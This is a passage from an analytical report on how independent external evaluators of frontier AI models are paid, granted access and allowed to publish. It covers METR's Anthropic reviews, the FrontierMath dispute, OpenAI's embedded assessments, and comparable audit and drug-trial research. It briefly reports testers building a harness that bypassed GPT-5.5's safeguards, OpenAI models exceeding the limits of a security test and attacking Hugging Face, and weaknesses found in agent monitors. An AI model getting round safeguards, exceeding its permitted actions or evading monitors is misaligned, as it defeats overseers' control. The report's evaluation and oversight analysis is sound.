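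OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding product. This guards against unrealistically poor set-ups, but it also gives OpenAI a say in which tools are used to test its models. Readers can judge most of the playbook's advice on its merits, and some of its examples are unflattering to OpenAI. One describes how AISI's testers used Codex to build a harness that got round GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

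### METR's review of a staff survey

Some outside evaluators examine a developer's evidence instead of testing its model. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. To support this claim that the models lacked an ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

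METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even if every employee had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

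Anthropic had reported that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold, but five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and explained that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest, because mistakes in the other direction go uncorrected.

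The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents' answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. The effect has also become harder to measure. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that developers were holding back from the study some of the tasks they would hate to do without AI, which removed cases where AI might have helped most.

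METR's broadest objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It had therefore reached Anthropic's conclusion from separate evidence. A reader of the review should give less weight to Anthropic's survey but may be more confident in the conclusion.

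The review also led to corrections. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and finished two versions of its review in April, one addressing the report as it stood and one accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later that year METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI. This time METR's staff worked as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company for a time with access to some of its internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The assessors interviewed about fifteen employees and studied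 data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR describing the access as "unprecedented". METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

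Scores for newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. Outsiders could not have obtained those internal scores by testing released products.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger. Most of the team settled on about 2, but they would not have been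 surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR stressed that the 80% share was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it.

Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth did not speed up. If compute had supplied half of earlier progress, research advances would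 have to come three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making labour nine times as productive only triples the rate of advances, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra also allowed for ideas getting harder to find and arrived at a figure of roughly ten. This is close to the poll average, but the match is not strong evidence because her result depends heavily on these assumptions.

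Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who did not work on the project or see the private version, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The public has data for the benchmark trend but has to trust METR on its cause. The benchmark trend is also not fully independent of Anthropic, which supplied the scores and adapted the index.

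The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. News reports tended to omit that limit. AP (2026) summarised the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included the limit and noted that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

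### Why willingness to disagree matters

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was literally true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

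The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with the October assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further, reading the October findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. In its share filing, Anthropic had said only that it might cross it imminently.

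Such disagreements make an evaluator's agreement more valuable. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises belief in a claim from 20% to only 22%. A stricter reviewer that approves 75% of true claims and 15% of false ones has a ratio of 5, and its approval raises belief to 56%. The stricter reviewer rejects more true claims, but its approval is much better evidence because it approves far fewer false ones.

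A critical reviewer also needs to distinguish strong claims from weak ones, because one that approved one claim in ten at random would be strict, but its approval would be worthless. METR's criticisms are more discriminating than that. In May it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the main argument for it, and explained which evidence had persuaded it instead. In March it reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and found most of the evidence clearly presented (METR, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so its October result is unlikely to reflect a wish to confirm its own view.

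METR has also published findings that developers probably did not welcome. METR's *Updates* lists exercises in which its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. This record matters most for the October assessment, where readers have to rely on METR's judgement because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

In both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, METR criticised parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right both times. But METR has not yet publicly told a company that gave it this much access that one of the company's models was too dangerous, so readers have little evidence of how readily it would do so.

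## Payment, access and the right to publish

METR could tell the public that it disagreed with Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers saw. A developer and an evaluator settle such matters in the access agreement, before anyone knows the results. The agreement covers who pays, who picks the questions, how much the evaluator can see and for how long, and who may publish.

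### METR, AISI and commercial testers

| | METR | AISI | Commercial testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly donors; developers supply free access and computing credits | The UK government | Usually the developer |
| Who picks the questions | METR, except when it reviews a developer's own argument | AISI | The client sets the subject, the tester the methods |
| Depth of access | Internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic | Unreleased models and details of some safeguards | Often models with fewer safeguards |
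| Length of access | Eleven weeks at Anthropic | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | Depends on the contract |
| Who may publish | METR, after the developer clears confidential material | AISI, which keeps some results private | The tester, if the developer approves |
| After an unfavourable finding | Can publish its disagreement | Can warn the developer and the government, and publish | Tells the client |

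OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, though a commercial tester, like the firms that review Anthropic's bug reports, may still want more work from the developer.

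The developer can also influence which questions outsiders examine. OpenAI ran its own experiment to test how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user trained it further. It asked outsiders to review the methods rather than run the test themselves, because few had the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI changed the experiment on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could therefore see where the reviewers had disagreed with the company, but OpenAI had still chosen what they would review.

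OpenAI's 2025 terms were strictest on publication. The company published illustrative excerpts from its contracts, which require an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes everything the assessor produces, the outputs of any model version not yet open to the public, and the terms of the contract itself. Read literally, that last item would stop an assessor from disclosing the conditions it worked under. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

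OpenAI said its review was meant to protect confidential information and check facts. A fact check can catch mistakes, but if the assessor and the company disagree about a fact, the company makes the final decision. In practice, METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular all published reports on OpenAI's models after such a review.

METR has accepted a narrower form of company approval. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically and does not tie it to product launches, so a developer can't avoid a review by delaying a release.

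None of these evaluators can stop a release, and the developer decides whom to invite next time. METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism so far. Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access three months after METR published its critical review of May 2026. But an evaluator that lost access after a critical report might not be free to explain why, so outsiders may hear mostly about the friendlier cases.

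### One favourable report out of ten

A developer's control over publication does the most damage when several evaluators test the same claim. Suppose ten evaluators work separately, and each has a 90% chance of confirming a true claim and a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a false one. If there were only one evaluator, a favourable report would have a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose the public sees a single favourable report because the developer withholds the other nine reports.

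If the claim is true, at least one of the ten will almost certainly confirm it. If the claim is false, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the developer has a 65% chance of getting a favourable report anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, the same as for the single endorsement in the first example.

| Evaluators at work | Chance of at least one favourable report on a false claim | Likelihood ratio of the published report | Belief, starting from 20% |
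|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |

The evaluator whose report was published may have done excellent work, and nothing in the report would reveal the problem. If readers could see all ten reports, they would find one confirmation and nine rejections, and could conclude that the claim was almost certainly false. The confirmation would cancel out one rejection, and the other eight would lower the odds that the claim was true by a factor of about 43 million, provided the evaluators' mistakes were independent.

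If readers know that there is only one evaluator, a favourable report keeps its ratio of 9 even if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one, because a false claim would still have produced a favourable report only 10% of the time. If the developer blocks every unfavourable report, readers should also lower their belief in the claim from 20% to about 3% when no report appears by the promised date. A developer can therefore make a favourable report more convincing by naming all its evaluators and their report dates before they start.

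### Access levels and AEF-1

An evaluator who is free to publish may still have seen too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale for describing access. The scale covers access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probability for each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train the model further on new examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal calculations.

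Grey-box access can make a measurement much more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately and has a 30% chance of choosing the right option. An evaluator with black-box access who asks ten times could easily see one right answer or five. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the 30% directly.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including early versions and versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
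| AL2 | Grey-box | Also the methods of the developer's own tests, in detail | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant gains in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluation. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. The 20 business days also come from the code. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even under AL1 they would have had at least four times as long.

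Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 feasible for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a closed model. An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. Testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had reported incidents in which its models, running in special test configurations, went beyond the intended limits of a security test.

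Black-box access is often enough to confirm that a model can do something. Deeper access matters more for confirming that it cannot, because further training may bring out an ability that prompting alone does not.

AEF-1, a standard published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The Forum is an association of testing organisations whose founding members include METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Under the standard, evaluators must have enough access to assess the particular property under test. Where relevant, they should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. If ordinary users can train the model further, evaluators should be able to as well.

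"Sufficient" is deliberately flexible, because testing one skill requires less access than reviewing a whole company's safeguards. But a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether the access was sufficient. AEF-1 sets a minimum, while AL1 to AL3 describe levels of access. An evaluator can still use AEF-1 as a checklist to tell readers which conditions a developer failed to meet.

### The FrontierMath affair

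The best-known dispute over an evaluator's terms concerned FrontierMath, a capability benchmark. When Epoch AI published it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored over 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the announcement.

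A contractor complained online in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch then gave a fuller account and apologised for not being more open. OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them, and could see most of them along with their solutions. It had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch was still preparing a hold-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test of the model.

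Seeing the problems can help a developer even if it keeps its promise not to train on them. The developer can work on the skills the problems require, and it can run the test privately and announce only a good score. Many readers assumed that FrontierMath was an independent exam, so they gave the 25% score more weight than it deserved.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, some 15 percentage points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. With samples of that size, chance would typically produce a gap of three or four points, so it cannot explain the difference.

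Several differences between the tests probably contributed to the gap. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% required a very large computing budget, and a lower score on its own chart was close to Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. OpenAI had also adjusted o3 for speed and everyday use before releasing it.

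The gap is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, because if it had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version would probably have kept much of the benefit. But the score OpenAI announced was for a different model and set-up from the one customers received. The same can happen whenever outsiders test a model before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. A report on such tests should therefore identify the version that produced each result.

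Epoch promised to be clearer with future contributors about funding and access to data. It withheld the solutions to about 50 of the original problems from OpenAI. In July 2025 it added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of its 48 private problems completely. This allowed a check for memorisation in January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, the opposite of the pattern memorised answers would have produced.

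Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models. When the tier launched, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. On a set of this size, that score means about one failure, so GPT-6 Astra presumably solved nearly all the withheld problems too.

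### OpenAI's four agreements

Most outside tests still take place shortly before release, when the model is nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo therefore calls for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

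OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic announced a similar plan. On 16 November the company named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

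| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
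| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |

The four groups will mostly examine how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, rather than confirm capabilities, but the terms would matter just as much for a capability claim. Apollo alone has agreed to supply about 100 person-weeks if its six staff are there full-time, compared with fewer than 30 for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

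Goodfire has the closest ties to OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but readers will have little reason to treat a favourable statement from it as independent.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff. Each assessor needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides on requests for further access. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses but cannot publish results about such models,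 so a serious problem in the newest model could stay out of the public report.

OpenAI cannot keep such a finding from its own overseers, because the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to that committee, and it will tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, using AEF-1 to describe the conditions. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts made the terms themselves confidential, so this disclosure is a real improvement.

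Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

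Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, and a formal statement from OpenAI is better evidence than one employee's recollection. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information that an assessor seeks internal access to find. It does the least harm if Apollo has enough access to check what employees tell it.

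### The critics and OpenAI's reply

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported several complaints about the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that their scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would probably be reluctant to make it on those terms.

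OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered some of OpenAI researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

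OpenAI has a point about standards, because AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluations in general and was not written for people working inside a company. It is also sensible to start with a limited pilot when outsiders will handle valuable secrets. But neither argument shows that the pilot matches Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

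The dispute grew in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision that was still under negotiation.

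Apollo had planned to assess four claims: that training does not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Data from one part of one model's training would be relevant mainly to the first. Nightingale concluded that the access was not enough to assess the claims. But Chen was referring to initial access, so OpenAI may intend to provide more later.

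EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If the access stays narrow and Apollo finds nothing wrong, that result would deserve little weight. Readers know about the limits on access only because Apollo is free to describe them in public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

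OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The dismissals matter to outside evaluators, who depend on employees willing to talk to them.

Korbak and Balesni told Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told AP that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

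Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, Korbak tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang opened an executive's email by accident, because the IT department had not removed access she had asked to give up, and she reported it within minutes.

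Each side has an interest in its own version, and outsiders cannot read the messages that would settle the dispute. The accounts may be partly compatible. If OpenAI's rules were changing during an emergency, an employee could have broken one while doing what colleagues considered normal work. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch is not neutral, because he helps AI whistleblowers, and his argument is strongest if the researchers' account is right.

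The dismissals could make staff more cautious, and reassuring interviews much less informative, whichever account is right. As an invented example, suppose four employees know about a serious problem, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. All four would stay silent about 6% of the time, so hearing of no problem would be fairly good evidence that none exists, with a likelihood ratio of 16. If fear reduced each employee's chance of speaking to 10%, all four would stay silent 66% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

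In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved contacts partly does this, because the people on it know they may talk to Apollo. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but Apollo's complaint suggests that the fear about access may have been justified.

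## Experiments on auditors and sponsored research

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, while METR relies mainly on donations. Too few evaluations are public to show whether this difference in funding changes what evaluators report. Researchers in other fields have measured how auditors' verdicts depend on who hires and pays them, most directly in a study of pollution auditors in India.

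### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements.

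Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly placed about half under a new system. They assigned those plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

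Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit, and their readings did not cluster just below it. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have polluted less on those days, but that would not explain the clustering in the auditors' readings, because real emissions vary too much to fall so neatly under a limit.

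| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess in the auditors' figure | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Chance that a "within the limit" report was true | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of such a report | 1.5 | 7 |

The excess, which Duflo and colleagues treat as false reporting, fell by about 80%. The last two rows follow from their estimates if auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation. Under the old system, a regulator learned very little from a report that a plant was within the limit, because auditors also reported about two-thirds of the readings over the limit as within it.

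Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution to 0.21 standard deviations below the level at the other plants, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. The regulator seldom shut down plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened or imposed closure in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.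 Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show which change made the auditors more truthful, because the new system introduced random assignment, payment from a central pool, a much higher fee and spot checks all at once. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without spot checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

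Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with software choosing the auditor and the plant paying a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment for environmental audits nationally and left the fees to later guidelines. These decisions show that regulators found random assignment practical, but they provide no new measurements of auditors' honesty.

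An Italian reform changed who chose municipal auditors without changing the rules on their pay. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their municipal budgets. The reform replaced their choice with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when the current auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that switched earlier with those that switched later. After the switch, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

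Vannutelli measured the state of the budgets, not the accuracy of the audits. Italian auditors also give advice, so better advice could explain some of the improvement. The draw brought almost 14,000 new people into the pool, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because budgets also improved in larger municipalities, where only experienced municipal auditors could serve. In 2019 the large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committees.

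A laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, tested more directly whether it matters that a company chooses and pays its auditor. Participants played companies with good or bad labour practices and auditors who saw imperfect evidence of those practices. Pensamiento and Valdés report in the paper's online appendix that auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the company had both chosen and paid them, 60% when it had only paid them, and 64% when it had done neither. In a second study the figures were 69%, 64% and 62%, and gaps that small could be due to chance.

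In the second study, the difference between auditors was larger than the averages suggest when the evidence pointed to bad practices. Auditors chosen by the company still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for the others. When the evidence pointed to good practices, all the groups gave favourable reports in 84% to 89% of cases. A favourable report was therefore about twice as likely after good evidence as after bad if the company had chosen the auditor, and about four times as likely otherwise. The chosen auditors did not think better of the company, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

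Companies also preferred lenient auditors. In each round, one company had first pick of two auditors. That company chose auditors with more than 80% favourable reports in 65% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. The participants were mostly about 20 years old and played for small sums, so professionals with a reputation to protect might behave differently.

### Company-sponsored drug trials

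A drug company that sponsors a trial usually does more than pay for it, and may also choose the question, design the study and decide what to publish. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

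The sponsored studies looked at least as well run as the others. Reviewers of medical research routinely check whether a trial assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, kept track of patients and reported all its planned outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But these checks cover how a team carried out a trial, and a well-run trial can still compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. The wording of conclusions can also mislead, and conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies.

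The ratio of 1.27 does not show how much weaker a sponsored result is as evidence. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of the drugs that don't. A favourable result from an independent trial then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If sponsorship raised both rates by the same factor, the likelihood ratio would still be 4. If all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, sponsored trials would favour 47% of those drugs, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.7.

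Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. In ScienceBlog's example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, but in only one of three with other funding. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the case for bias depends on the whole set of trials.

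Oostrom found that publication bias explained an important part of the difference, since unfavourable trials were less likely to be published, and suggested that registering trials before they start may help. Another study, described in ProMarket, found that the bias was larger for drugs with more distinctive side effects, which let doctors guess who was taking them. If so, sponsorship also affects how doctors judge their patients, and publishing every trial would not remove all of the bias.

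### Credit ratings

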